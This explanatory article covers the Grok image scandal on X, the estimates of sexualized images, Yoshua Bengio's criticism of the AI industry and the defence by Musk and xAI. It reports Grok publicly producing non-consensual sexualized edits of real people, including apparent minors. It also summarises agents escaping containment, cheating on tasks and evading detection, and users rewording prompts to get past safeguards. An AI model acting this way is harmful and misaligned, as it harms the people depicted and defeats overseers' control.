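# Yoshua Bengio's criticism of the AI industry over Grok's sexualized images (January 2026)

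## The Grok image scandal of December 2025 and January 2026

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, its built-in AI chatbot, to alter photographs of real people so that they appeared in bikinis, underwear or less. Most of the people pictured were women, and some were children. Grok's account posted the results publicly on X, and within two weeks it had published millions of images, a large share of them sexualized. In January the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, told The Guardian that the AI industry was "too unconstrained". How far one company's scandal supports a charge against the whole industry depends partly on what Grok could do and for whom, and on how reliable the numbers are. Headlines tended to oversimplify these details.

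Nudification is the use of AI to alter a photograph of a clothed person so that the person appears undressed or nearly so. This definition includes "nearly" because the typical Grok image showed a woman in swimwear or underwear. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of a request board on the forum 4chan, instead uses the word for "sexually explicit" depictions of real people. Non-consensual intimate imagery is a wider term for nude or sexualized pictures of a real person made or shared without that person's agreement, whether with a camera or with software. How much clothing takes a picture out of that category varies by country. According to *Grok'd*, by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a research group that investigates online abuse, British law makes it a crime to share an AI image that exposes breasts, buttocks or genitals, even if the person is wearing transparent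 clothing or underwear.

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means sexual imagery of minors, which many legal systems ban even when it is AI-generated. A guardrail is a limit that keeps an AI product from doing harm. Technical guardrails are built into the product, such as a filter that blocks a request or a finished image. Societal guardrails act from outside the product and include laws, regulators, legal liability and a company's board.

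### A chatbot that answers in public

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok in November 2023 and owned X at the time of the scandal. People could use the chatbot in three ways, which the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, in *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the findings of an investigation under the country's federal privacy law, takes care to keep apart. A user could open a private chat with Grok inside X. A user could go to Grok's own app or website. Or a user could write "@Grok" in a reply beneath somebody's post, and the Grok account would answer in the same thread. Output from the private chat and the standalone app stays with the user unless he or she passes on a link. An @Grok reply on a public thread is public by default, and almost everything that researchers counted in January 2026 came from those replies.

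Software that undresses people in photographs existed years before the Grok scandal. Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026) pointed out that, until Grok, people found it mostly on niche websites and Telegram channels, and using it usually took some effort or money. Users also had to save the photograph, run the program, and find a place to post the result where the victim or her acquaintances might see it. Sameer P of the RATI Foundation, an Indian charity, told The Quint that people used to look for such content outside the platform and then bring it in, but could now generate it inside the platform in a split second.

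Users could ask @Grok to edit a photograph that was already posted on X. They needed no separate tool, no skill and no connection with the person pictured, and the edited version appeared directly under the original, where the same audience could see it. Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, posted a picture of herself in a red dress just before midnight on New Year's Eve. The next day, her notifications showed that strangers were asking Grok to strip her to a bikini. She told Reuters she assumed the bot would never do it, but nearly naked pictures of her were soon circulating on X. When she protested there, other users asked for more explicit ones.

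Anyone reading a public thread can see a request that worked and paste it under another photograph, which has no real equivalent in a private app. CIR found similar or repeated wording in more than half of the abusive requests it collected on 7 January.

The older apps were worse in one respect, because many produce full nudes, while the @Grok account mostly stopped at underwear. Maiberg (2025) made this comparison in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Will 'Remove Her Clothes' In Public, On X*, written for the news site 404 Media, but still judged Grok's function particularly bad because it was so easy to reach and the altered picture often appeared beneath the woman's own post.

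People also mostly used the account under other people's posts. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, examined 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Some 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of cases the user had not written the post above. Many of these users only wanted a question answered, while at least a quarter of the mentions asked for an image. The percentages therefore describe how people used @Grok in general, not how many edits lacked consent.

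### From the first cases to 14 January

xAI began letting users edit a photograph by replying to it about eight months before the scandal broke. According to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, the company added image generation to Grok in August 2024, extended it to the @Grok account in March 2025, and about a month later let users tell the account to edit existing pictures.

Abuse followed almost at once. On 6 May 2025, after a tip from Kolina Koltai of the investigative group Bellingcat, Maiberg reported that users were replying to women's photographs with requests that Grok undress them. Grok returned pictures of the women in lingerie or bikinis, but requests for full nudity failed. Newcombe noted in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is as Gross as You Might Expect* that the practice seems to have caught on first in Kenya. When a South African activist asked the chatbot to explain itself, it produced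 a text about "a gap in our safeguards". Such generated text is not a company statement, and X did not answer 404 Media's questions. After the report, Grok began refusing requests to undress women, according to Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes*. xAI could evidently block these requests in May, but by December they were succeeding again.

In July xAI replaced its image model with Grok Imagine, which was better at preserving the face in the original photograph. A "spicy" mode followed in August. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) records that this mode allowed adult content, including full nudity, on Grok's website. A reporter for The Verge (2025) tested the video version and got topless videos of a famous singer on the first attempt, without asking for nudity. The same month, a group of civil-society organisations warned in a letter that xAI was a small step away from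 "a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes" (realistic AI-made pictures of real people). Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, an AI watchdog that signed the letter, told Reuters in January that this was basically what had happened.

On 23 and 24 December, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's. Many accounts of the scandal begin with this button. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* dates the feature to 29 December, but the earlier date comes from the Privacy Commissioner, who had submissions from both companies. The button cannot fully explain the surge in images that researchers measured, because those images came from the @Grok account, which had been editing photographs since the spring. The button sent users to Grok's website, where they could edit a picture and then download or post it. It probably did much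 to make people aware that editing was possible, and the Commissioner treats its arrival as the moment when the risk on X rose.

X and xAI say they learned of the problem on 28 December and started a crisis procedure that day. The @Grok account posted an apology the same day for an image of two girls, estimated to be 12 to 16 years old, in sexualized clothing.

On 31 December Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, along with one of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body superimposed on it. The New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) found that the @Grok account had posted 311,762 images in the nine days before those posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, a fourteenfold rise from about 35,000 a day to about 490,000. The timing makes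 Musk's posts a likely trigger for the surge, but requests to undress people had already been growing throughout December, and nobody can say how large the surge would have been without his posts.

On 2 January, Reuters counted 102 attempts in ten minutes, around midday on the US east coast, to have Grok put people in bikinis. Most targeted young women. Grok complied fully in at least 21 cases and partly in seven more, a little over a quarter of the total. The sample is tiny, and most of the requests disappeared from X within 90 minutes. But it is the only count that tracks requests through to their results, as the larger studies cover only the finished images.

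X introduced its first restriction on 8 January, or on 9 January by some accounts, when it limited image generation through the @Grok account to paying subscribers. AI Forensics found that verified accounts had made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. If nobody had subscribed to keep making images, a paywall alone would have cut the volume by roughly three quarters, but anyone who paid could still have used the function. xAI told the Privacy Commissioner that on 8 January it also stopped the account from answering requests for sexualized pictures of identifiable people.

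xAI's claim that the block had been running since 8 January is a little hard to reconcile with X's announcement on 14 January. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported that X said it had put in technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis", including for paying users. The later announcement may be partly explained by the early version of the block letting some images through. AI Forensics took a fresh sample on 13 and 14 January and found people in minimal attire in fewer than 10% of the images, down from about half at the end of December. Most of the fall had therefore happened by the time of the announcement, which lends xAI's account some support.

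Under the new rule, X blocked users everywhere from editing images to put real people in revealing clothing, but it blocked newly generated pictures of that kind only where they are illegal, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an article in a DeepLearning.AI newsletter. xAI says it extended its safeguards to the private chat and the standalone app on the same day, but Conger and colleagues reported on 22 January that the app and the website still let users make sexual images in private.

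### How many images

X and xAI have published no count of their own. When the Privacy Commissioner asked for a breakdown, X replied that by 6 March 2026 it had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada. xAI said it had no reliable way to produce a breakdown for the standalone app. All larger figures come from outsiders who collected the @Grok account's public posts, so they exclude images that people made privately. The Commissioner declined to take a position on the exact volume.

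Conger and colleagues based their total of 4.4 million images on data from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. They ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images Grok had posted from 1 to 7 January. One model identified images containing women, and the other classified images as sexual or not. Reporters then checked a selection by hand. At least 41% of the images met both criteria, which is equivalent to 1.8 million of the 4.4 million. Random sampling error is very small with this many images, but the estimate depends on the second model's threshold for classifying an image as sexual and on the assumption that the week was representative of the full nine days.

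The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit that studies online hate and disinformation, arrived at about three million. It is no neutral party in Musk's eyes: he sued it in 2023 over research on hate speech on X, and a court dismissed the case. Its arithmetic is open to inspection, however. The Center drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok had posted over eleven days from 29 December, and used an AI tool to sort them. The results, which The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces, show 12,995 sexualized images in the sample. If the sample is a fair miniature of the whole, the same share should hold for all the images:

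$$\frac{12{,}995}{20{,}000} \times 4.62 \text{ million} \approx 3.00 \text{ million}$$

Each image in the sample thus represents about 231 images on X. A random sample of this size gives a precise estimate of a common feature. Chance alone would shift the 65% by well under one percentage point, or some 30,000 images either way out of a total of three million. The definition of a sexualized image could shift it much more, because it is broad enough to include an ordinary beach picture. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* quotes the definition, which covers photorealistic images showing a person in a sexual position or situation, a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or sexual fluids.

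The Times's estimate of 1.8 million covers only images of women, while the Center's three million covers images of everybody. The Times also described its estimate as conservative, and the Center's definition includes all swimwear. The difference in dates explains little of the gap, because the Center's two additional days fell before the surge and added only about 200,000 images to the total. For women alone the estimates are close, since The Independent gives the Center's figure as almost two million. That would leave about a million sexualized images of people other than women, more than one would expect from the sample in *Grok Unleashed*, where 81% of the people in minimal attire presented as women. A different week and a different classifier may explain the discrepancy.

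The Center's best-known number is its estimate for children, which is much less reliable than the three million. The sample contained 101 sexualized images of people who appeared to be clearly under 18, which scales up in the same way to 23,338. This figure is the middle of a range, though news reports often wrote "more than 23,000", as if it were a minimum. With so few cases, sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and the AI tool's errors add further uncertainty. Ten wrong judgements of age in the sample, all in the same direction, would change the estimate by about 2,300.

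Bouchaud offers a partial check, based on a different set of 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January, which he does not present as exhaustive. He used Google's Gemini, an AI model, to classify what each image showed. It found people in minimal attire in 53% of the images, and a manual check of 100 images confirmed the proportions. It put the person's apparent age at 18 or younger in 2% of the images, or about 400. Most of those 400 people were not in minimal attire, so readers who have taken the 2% for a share of sexualized children are mistaken. Bouchaud went through the 400 images by hand and found 30 of young or very young girls and women in bikinis or transparent clothes.

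Thirty in 20,000 is 0.15%, compared with the Center's 0.5%. Applied to 4.6 million images, the lower rate would give around 7,000. The Center's rate can be expected to be higher because its study covers the surge itself and counts sexual poses as well as clothing. Still, the gap between 7,000 and the Center's 23,000 suggests that the exact figure is not very reliable. It is reasonable to infer from either study that Grok made thousands of sexualized pictures of children.

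The figure of 23,000 uses the Center's own definition of sexualized images of children, which includes a child in swimwear, so it is not a count of CSAM. The Center also took steps to avoid viewing material that might be illegal. The legal test for CSAM varies by country and usually depends on the pose, focus and context of the picture. Some of the images would very likely meet it and others would not, but nobody has sorted them. According to Engadget, 29% of the sexualized images of children in the sample were still accessible on X on 15 January.

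The figure of 6,700 an hour is older than either of the big estimates and is based on less evidence. Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher of social media and deepfakes, followed the @Grok account for 24 hours from 5 to 6 January and counted about 6,700 images an hour that were "sexually suggestive or nudifying". The other five leading websites for such content averaged 79 an hour, according to *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a Bloomberg article carried by The Star. Grok produced about 85 times as many as the five sites combined if 79 is their total, or about 17 times as many if it is the average for each site, and the article's wording allows either reading. The comparison also covers only images shown on those websites, and private apps may produce far more than anyone sees.

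Oh's number is lower than the later ones. The Center's estimate is equivalent to more than 11,000 an hour, and Conger and colleagues' estimate to more than 8,000 for women alone. Oh also calculated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualized, a far higher share than anyone else found. If that percentage applies to the same day, she was seeing about 7,900 images an hour in total, while the Times data imply an average of 20,000. She probably missed more than half of what the account posted, and the images she collected may have been more sexualized than the rest. Her number, reported in the middle of the surge, was the right order of magnitude, but it is too unreliable to multiply over longer periods.

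All of these studies share a limitation that makes it hard to call the images "non-consensual". The Center saw only finished images, not the requests or the original photographs. As The Independent explains, it could not tell which images were edits and which Grok had made from a text description, whether an original had already been sexualized, or whether the person pictured had agreed. Even a joke like Musk's picture of himself in a bikini would fit the definition. People who repeat the estimate tend to leave out this caveat. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an entry in the organisation's AI incident monitor with an AI-written summary, describes the estimated three million images as "non-consensual".

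How many of the images were non-consensual is unknown. CIR gathered about 1,600 requests from one hour on 7 January; 72% concerned women, and 98% of those were sexualized. But CIR said it had searched by theme and keyword, so these percentages don't show what share of all requests were abusive. The better evidence is indirect. People overwhelmingly called on @Grok under other users' posts, most of the requests Reuters watched on 2 January were attempts to edit photographs of young women, and only 6% of the images in Bouchaud's sample showed public figures. Edits of ordinary people's photographs without their consent very likely number many hundreds of thousands.

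## What Yoshua Bengio said and the argument behind it

The Guardian published Bengio's comment on 15 January 2026, the day after X announced that it had stopped Grok from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothes. He was giving the interview because LawZero, the nonprofit AI safety laboratory he had founded in Montreal the year before, was announcing its first board members, including the historian Yuval Noah Harari (LawZero, 2026). The reporter, Dan Milmo, asked him what the furore over Grok showed about the state of the AI industry.

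In The Guardian's *Grok Scandal Highlights How AI Industry is ‘Too Unconstrained’, Tech Pioneer Says* (2026), Bengio conceded that the situation across the sector was "not completely a free for all", but said it was "too unconstrained" and needed to be addressed. He said frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose models, were making ever more powerful systems "without the appropriate technical and societal guardrails", and that this was having "more and more visible negative effects on people". Part of the remedy, he said, was better governance, including putting people of moral standing on company boards. He added that the matter was not purely technical, because somebody also has to decide which choices about AI are morally right.

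None of Bengio's quoted sentences mentions Grok, X, xAI or Musk. The connection to the images comes from Milmo's question and from the headline, which includes "too unconstrained" but omits the concession. The call to address the situation is Milmo's paraphrase and has no deadline, so it does not amount to a demand for immediate correction.

### From deep learning to AI safety

Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, helped develop deep learning, which the companies he criticises now depend on. Chatbots and image generators both use deep learning, in which a network of many layers learns from examples instead of following written rules. Bengio shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun.

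For most of his career, Bengio did not worry much about where the work was heading. In an open letter to AI researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) admits that he played down colleagues' warnings so that he could go on doing work he loved. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 changed his mind. In 2023, according to LawZero's biography *Yoshua Bengio*, he decided to spend the rest of his career working to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. He told Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, that he had felt "desperate" at the time and had "no notion of how we could fix the problem". Among his fellow laureates, Hinton shares his alarm, but LeCun has said he does not think today's systems pose catastrophic risks.

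Bengio feared that people could lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves. Grok's images don't fit that fear well, because the chatbot was doing what users told it to do. Goldman's interview, published the same day as Milmo's, discusses deception, self-preservation and hidden goals in AI systems at length but does not mention Grok. When he answered Milmo, Bengio applied an argument he had formed mainly about future catastrophes to a harm that had already happened. The argument may still be good, but it needs checking against the facts of this case.

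### The International AI Safety Report on sexual deepfakes

Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of research on advanced AI that contains more evidence on this kind of harm. The review grew out of a summit of governments at Bletchley Park in 2023. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which came out in February 2026. The report makes no policy recommendations and carries a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the Chair's own views. It considers only evidence published before December 2025, so the surge on X came too late to be included.

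The team classes sexual deepfakes as a form of malicious use, alongside fraud and blackmail. AI tools can now use photographs of a person to produce highly realistic pictures or videos of them in sexual scenarios. Many are free or cheap and need no technical skill. Women and girls are the main targets, and the vast majority of nudification apps are explicitly for use on women.

Estimates of how common sexual deepfakes are come from separate studies that measured different things. One estimated that 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic, which doesn't show how many there are. In Britain, 15% of adults reported seeing pornographic deepfake images. In a survey of more than 16,000 people across ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had generated non-consensual intimate images of them. That is roughly 350 people, and it includes only those who knew or believed that such images existed and were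 willing to say so.

The evidence on children is more limited. A 2023 study found hundreds of images of child sexual abuse in an open dataset that developers had used to train popular image models. Schools have reported pupils making pornographic pictures of classmates, mostly girls, but the team says the overall prevalence is unclear.

Bengio and his co-writers state that AI-generated sexual content has become more prevalent. They cite, among other evidence, the number of events in the OECD's incident database, which has risen significantly since 2021. But that count covers every kind of harmful AI-generated content, and it would also rise if journalists paid the subject more attention. The team acknowledges that systematic data is lacking. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release from the Chair's office, is worded less cautiously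 and describes non-consensual intimate imagery as "increasingly common".

Bengio and colleagues write that many systems have protections against sexual deepfakes, but that users can sometimes get round them or find a tool that has none. That describes abusers working against a developer's defences, whereas on X in December, users mostly just asked Grok for the images and often got them. The team also points out that labels and detection software are not enough for content that does harm even when everybody knows it is artificial. Their example is CSAM, but the point applies equally to the bikini pictures, which the Grok account posted under its own name and which could humiliate the person shown without fooling anyone. Prevention is more relevant here, and the methods the team lists include limiting access to vetted users, filtering requests and outputs, and removing sexual material from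 a model's training data.

### The argument step by step

Set out in order, Bengio's answer to Milmo comes to this:

1. Frontier AI companies are building increasingly powerful systems.
2. The technical and societal guardrails on those systems have not kept pace.
3. The wider the gap between power and guardrails, the more the systems harm people.
4. So visible harm is growing, and the industry needs tighter limits.

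Bengio implied a link between the gap and the harm when he said that the effects were happening "because" companies build without proper guardrails. The harm was already plain to see, so his case depends on whether this explanation fits better than the alternatives, such as the simpler one that a single company was careless.

Few people dispute that AI systems have become more powerful. Bengio and colleagues illustrated this for images by giving four tools, released between March 2022 and November 2025, the same request for a person presenting a diagram of cell division. The later results are much more realistic. Greater power probably contributed somewhat to the scandal, since xAI's newer image model was better at preserving a person's face. But the abuse had begun with the older model, and the specialist apps were older still. The larger change was how easily and publicly people on X could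 create sexualized images. An argument about how widely companies release their systems would therefore fit the case better than one about how powerful the systems are.

It is harder to say whether guardrails have kept pace, partly because "appropriate" has no fixed meaning and the interview offers no measure of it. The safety report finds that technical safeguards are improving and that it has become harder to trick a model into harmful output, though users still sometimes manage it by rewording a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Twelve companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of their most capable models. Such efforts remain largely voluntary, and only a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of them into law. Bengio's claim could still be true, since safeguards can improve and still fall behind. Showing that they are falling behind would require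 measuring both capabilities and safeguards, and the report warns that tests before release do not reliably predict real-world risk.

Grok is also an awkward example of a technical lag. The refusals of May 2025 and the steep fall in such images in January suggest that xAI could limit the abuse but for some time did not. The case better supports the other half of Bengio's phrase, about societal guardrails, because nothing outside the company seems to have forced it to act before the images spread.

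Bengio was careful to say that the negative effects were becoming more visible, which can happen without their becoming more common. Researchers could count the Grok account's public pictures but not those that people make in private apps, so some of the apparent growth is growth in what outsiders can observe. But public posting was itself part of the harm. One surge cannot establish a trend, and the longer record consists largely of incident reports, with the gaps already mentioned.

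Bengio gave the least support for extending his criticism from Grok to the whole industry. He named no other company and made no comparison, and little in the interview would persuade a reader who blames Musk's management. To support the broader claim, he would need to show that some pressure acts on every frontier company and could have led to the same result elsewhere.

### Incentives, insurance and licences

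He describes such pressure in other interviews. At a 2026 summit in Copenhagen, in remarks transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI regulation*, he said that stronger guardrails would quite likely cost more, and that companies "might not do the right thing" unless somebody forced them. He told Goldman that competition pushes companies to build ever more powerful systems, and that their leaders come to see their own work as inherently good. He said psychologists call this motivated cognition, in which people do not even allow themselves thoughts that threaten their self-image. He said this had also applied to him earlier in his career.

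A company pays for a guardrail, but other people suffer if it is missing, so the company has too little reason to build it, a familiar problem in economics. In November 2025, before the Grok scandal, Bengio (2025) backed liability insurance for AI developers as one way to shift the cost of harm to them. He wrote on the social network Bluesky that it could be "an excellent market-based incentive" for safety and was an option worth considering. He linked to a Financial Times article with a blunter headline, which described him as calling on governments to force companies to buy "nuclear-style insurance".

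Under such a scheme, the law makes a developer liable for damage its systems cause and requires it to carry insurance. Because the insurer will have to pay the claims, it charges a careless developer more or refuses cover until the developer adds safeguards, so being careful saves the developer money. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, compares this effect to fire insurance in a blog post. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours but gains nothing from protecting them. An insurer that covers the whole neighbourhood saves money whenever a fire does not spread, so it can have more reason than any single homeowner to invest in prevention.

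This scheme depends on liability. An insurer has no reason to care about altered photographs unless the people in them can win damages from the developer, not just from the anonymous users who typed the requests. Bengio's short post does not say which harms should count.

In September he asked for more direct control, calling at the United Nations for frontier AI to be licensed (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). A week earlier he had told the news agency AFP that the technology needed guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls, backed by institutions and treaties (The Korea Times, 2026, *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*). Licensing would require a company to satisfy a regulator before going ahead, whereas insurance lets it go ahead and pay for any damage later.

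### A harsher judgement by the autumn

Bengio's comments in April help clarify what he means by "unconstrained". Anthropic, a frontier AI company, had built a model called Mythos with unusual hacking abilities and released it only to organisations it chose. Some people praised the company's caution, but Bengio told Fortune (2026) that it made no sense for "private individuals" to decide the fate of everyone else's infrastructure, and asked about the companies and countries that had no access. In his sense, a company that restrains itself is still unconstrained if nobody outside it has a say in the decision. By that standard, X's January restrictions would not have satisfied him even if they had worked perfectly, as long as X was free to lift them.

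His tone became harsher after a series of incidents with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. In a speech at the UN Security Council on 23 September, Bengio described agents that had escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection and launched coordinated cyberattacks. He said the companies admit that their products pose catastrophic risks but offer no convincing technical solutions and keep racing.

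Bengio went further in the October open letter, writing that none of the companies is prepared to build AI safely. He thought their internal safety work was not slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the main goal of releasing the next model. He also did not expect sufficient regulation in time, even though the companies were asking for it. He acknowledged real reasons to stay at a frontier company, such as access to information the public does not have, but urged employees who put safety first to leave. In late November he was still warning that "we're racing towards huge dangers", which CBS News used for its headline.

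*Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, a blog post Bengio published in September, contains his fullest explanation of why he expects the agents' behaviour to get worse. He explains that developers train a model by trial and error, making rewarded behaviour more likely. The trained system acts as if it were pursuing whatever its training rewarded, and a larger model trained for longer is better at finding ways to achieve it, including ways that nobody wanted. He presents this as a set of hypotheses. He holds the developers accountable because they chose this path and could correct it with different training and effective governance.

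If Bengio is right, there is a specific reason for harm to grow with capability; he gave no such reason in the Guardian interview. But it applies to systems that act against their instructions, and Grok was following instructions when it edited the images. The agent incidents of 2026 make his criticism of the industry more plausible in general, but they do little to confirm his explanation of what happened on X.

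## The defence made by Elon Musk and xAI

Unlike Bengio, who blamed the companies that build AI systems, Musk and his companies blamed the people who misused Grok. Roboin's *Misuse of Grok image editing on X is surging* (2026) reports that an X user called DogeDesigner compared Grok to a pen, since the person holding a pen decides what to write. Musk replied on 3 January that people who made illegal content with Grok would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". X's Safety account repeated the warning and said that X removes illegal material, permanently suspends accounts and works with governments and the police where necessary.

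The companies later added that they had promptly tightened Grok's protections after "bad actors" found ways to misuse it. Musk also argued that governments threatening to ban X were using the images as an excuse for censorship.

### The person who writes the request

The makers of general-purpose tools are not usually liable for what buyers do with them. If a voyeur takes photographs through a window, the police pursue the voyeur, not the camera company. Even some of Musk's critics hold a version of this view. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User*, a scathing blog post, remarks that users rather than platforms should normally be liable for their own violations. FIRE, an American free-speech group, says that people shown in Grok's images may be able to sue the users who made or shared them, and "in limited cases, developers", for invasion of privacy or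 defamation.

Software also has trouble recognising consent. In *Grok, ‘Censorship,’ & the Collapse of Accountability*, DiResta and Szóka (2026) point out that a company can generally identify CSAM from the image itself or by matching it against a database, but needs reports to learn that an adult did not agree to a picture. Some adults did agree. According to Gold's CNN report, *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*, the detection company Copyleaks found that the trend may have started with adult performers who asked Grok for sexualized pictures of themselves as marketing. Still, people on X mostly called on Grok under somebody else's post, which was often a good clue that the person pictured had not agreed.

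Musk's comparison with uploading is of limited help to xAI, because X only hosts the pictures users upload, whereas xAI's model makes the pictures users request from @Grok and the Grok account publishes them. The difference matters in American law because Section 230, the statute that shields websites from most liability for what their users post, does not cover content that a company develops even "in part". DiResta and Szóka think Grok's edits are content of that kind.

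The warning also applied only to "illegal" content. Talking Points Memo's *Will Musk’s Grok Be Held Accountable for Flood of Sexualized, Fake Images* explains that the Take It Down Act, the American law of May 2025 against non-consensual intimate imagery, defines an intimate picture as one showing uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus or a woman's nipples. A typical bikini edit shows none of these. Under that law, a user would face no penalty for uploading such an edit, so "the same consequences" would mean none for having Grok make it. X's own rules were stricter, banning content that "sexually objectifies an individual without their consent". X could have enforced that rule against the bikini pictures even if they were legal, but neither Musk nor the Safety account mentioned it on 3 January.

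### From jokes to restrictions

Before 3 January the companies had said very little. xAI answered journalists with an automated email reading "Legacy Media Lies". On New Year's Day, an xAI employee thanked a user who had complained that Grok could put children in bikinis, and said the team was looking into tightening the guardrails. Musk was still joking about the bikini images. Besides the picture of himself, he reposted one of Bill Gates, and on 2 January he wrote that he could not stop laughing at one of a toaster.

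News reports that week often quoted an admission of "lapses in safeguards". The @Grok account posted those words on 2 January, but Gold notes that Grok wrote them in response to user prompts. Grok also wrote its apology for the image of two girls at a user's request, according to Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok’s “apology”* (2026). The employee's reply is better evidence of what the company accepted, though it concedes only that the guardrails could be tighter. X Safety finally responded two days later but did not apologise for what Grok could do, as the Ars Technica article *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* observed.

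On 14 January Musk wrote that he was "not aware" of Grok having made any naked pictures of minors, adding, "Literally zero." TechCrunch's *Musk denies awareness of Grok sexual underage images* quotes the rest of the post, in which he said that Grok makes images only when users ask and refuses anything illegal under local law. He also said that "adversarial hacking" of prompts may sometimes produce something unexpected, and that the company fixes the bug immediately when this happens.

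Most of the complaints were about images of adult women in revealing clothing, and the best-known estimate for children included pictures of them in swimwear. Musk's statement could therefore be true and still leave nearly all of the scandal unaddressed. Fortune (2026) reported that a European Commission spokesman had complained of "explicit sexual content with some output generated with child-like images", so TechRadar slightly overstated the case when it described Musk as denying a charge that nobody had made. Michael Goodyear, a law professor, suggested to TechCrunch that Musk focused on children because the Take It Down Act sets higher penalties for images of them, up to three years in prison compared with two for images of adults.

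Outsiders cannot check Musk's claim that he was "not aware" of such images. As a description of what Grok had made, "zero" is hard to reconcile with a lawsuit xAI filed in July, in which the company alleges that one man had been misusing Grok since early December to create CSAM. "Adversarial hacking" is also an odd term for what happened on X, where many users had simply asked Grok to put someone in a bikini.

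Later on 14 January X announced the restrictions described earlier and declared "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation, "non-consensual nudity, and unwanted sexual content". The restrictions went further than anything Musk had said, because the block on edits did not depend on local law. X promised to block newly generated pictures only "in those jurisdictions where it’s illegal", The Washington Times (2026) reported.

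At about the same time, Musk wrote that with the adult setting on, Grok was supposed to allow upper-body nudity of "imaginary adult humans (not real ones)", much as R-rated films do, with variations by region. The Shortcut's *Grok will no longer make people wear bikinis when prompted* quoted the remark. The rule is coherent, and if Grok had applied it to bikinis as well as nudity, there would have been little to complain about.

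By May, xAI had a published policy that applied whether or not the images were legal. *Reporting non-consensual intimate content* (2026) prohibits sharing real or AI-made images that show an identifiable person "in an intimate or sexual context" without consent, and explains how to have them removed.

xAI, by then called SpaceXSI, most recently defended itself on 23 November 2026, when Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies over Grok. In a statement reported by the Associated Press in Rankin (2026), *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, the company called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent", whether real or AI-generated, and said that "explicit images of real people made without their consent" had no place on X or in Grok. It said it had acted promptly against misuse by "bad actors" and that the authorities should prosecute them "to the fullest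 extent of the law". The tone was very different from that of the automated email, but the company still blamed users.

Whether the company acted "promptly" depends on the starting date. X and xAI say they learned of the problem on 28 December. The first restriction came after 11 or 12 days, depending on the account, and the main announcement came after 17. The press had first reported that Grok was undressing women in May 2025, eight months before the company acted.

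### The argument about censorship

In January the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, said all options were open, including a ban on X. Musk answered that the British government wanted "any excuse for censorship". DiResta and Szóka report that he also described calls to curtail Grok as an effort to "suppress free speech", and that the US State Department backed him by warning Britain that nothing was "off the table".

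One reasonable argument is that banning a social network over one of its functions would also cut off a great deal of lawful speech. DiResta and Szóka, who are critical of Musk, make a similar point about the senators who wanted Apple and Google to drop the apps, but add that X could easily get them reinstated by suspending image editing until it was fixed. FIRE also notes that the First Amendment generally protects nudity and sexual content involving adults, and in 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-generated child sexual imagery that involved no real child.

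Musk had also favoured permissive products before the scandal. In August 2025 he posted that a "spicy mode" had helped earlier technologies such as VHS succeed, and one of Gold's sources said Musk had long been unhappy about "over-censoring" on Grok.

DiResta and Szóka argue that Musk and his allies use the word "censorship" for three different claims: that someone is removing speech, that the removal is illegal, and that it violates the values behind free speech. The first is true whenever X deletes a picture. The second is false when X does the deleting, because the First Amendment restrains the government and not private companies. It is weak even against American laws on such images, because the pictures at issue showed real people. Several federal appeals courts have ruled that the Constitution does not protect CSAM made by altering pictures of real children, and six state supreme courts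 have upheld laws against non-consensual pornography. The third is a moral claim, which is hard for Musk to make when X's own rules forbid the same material.

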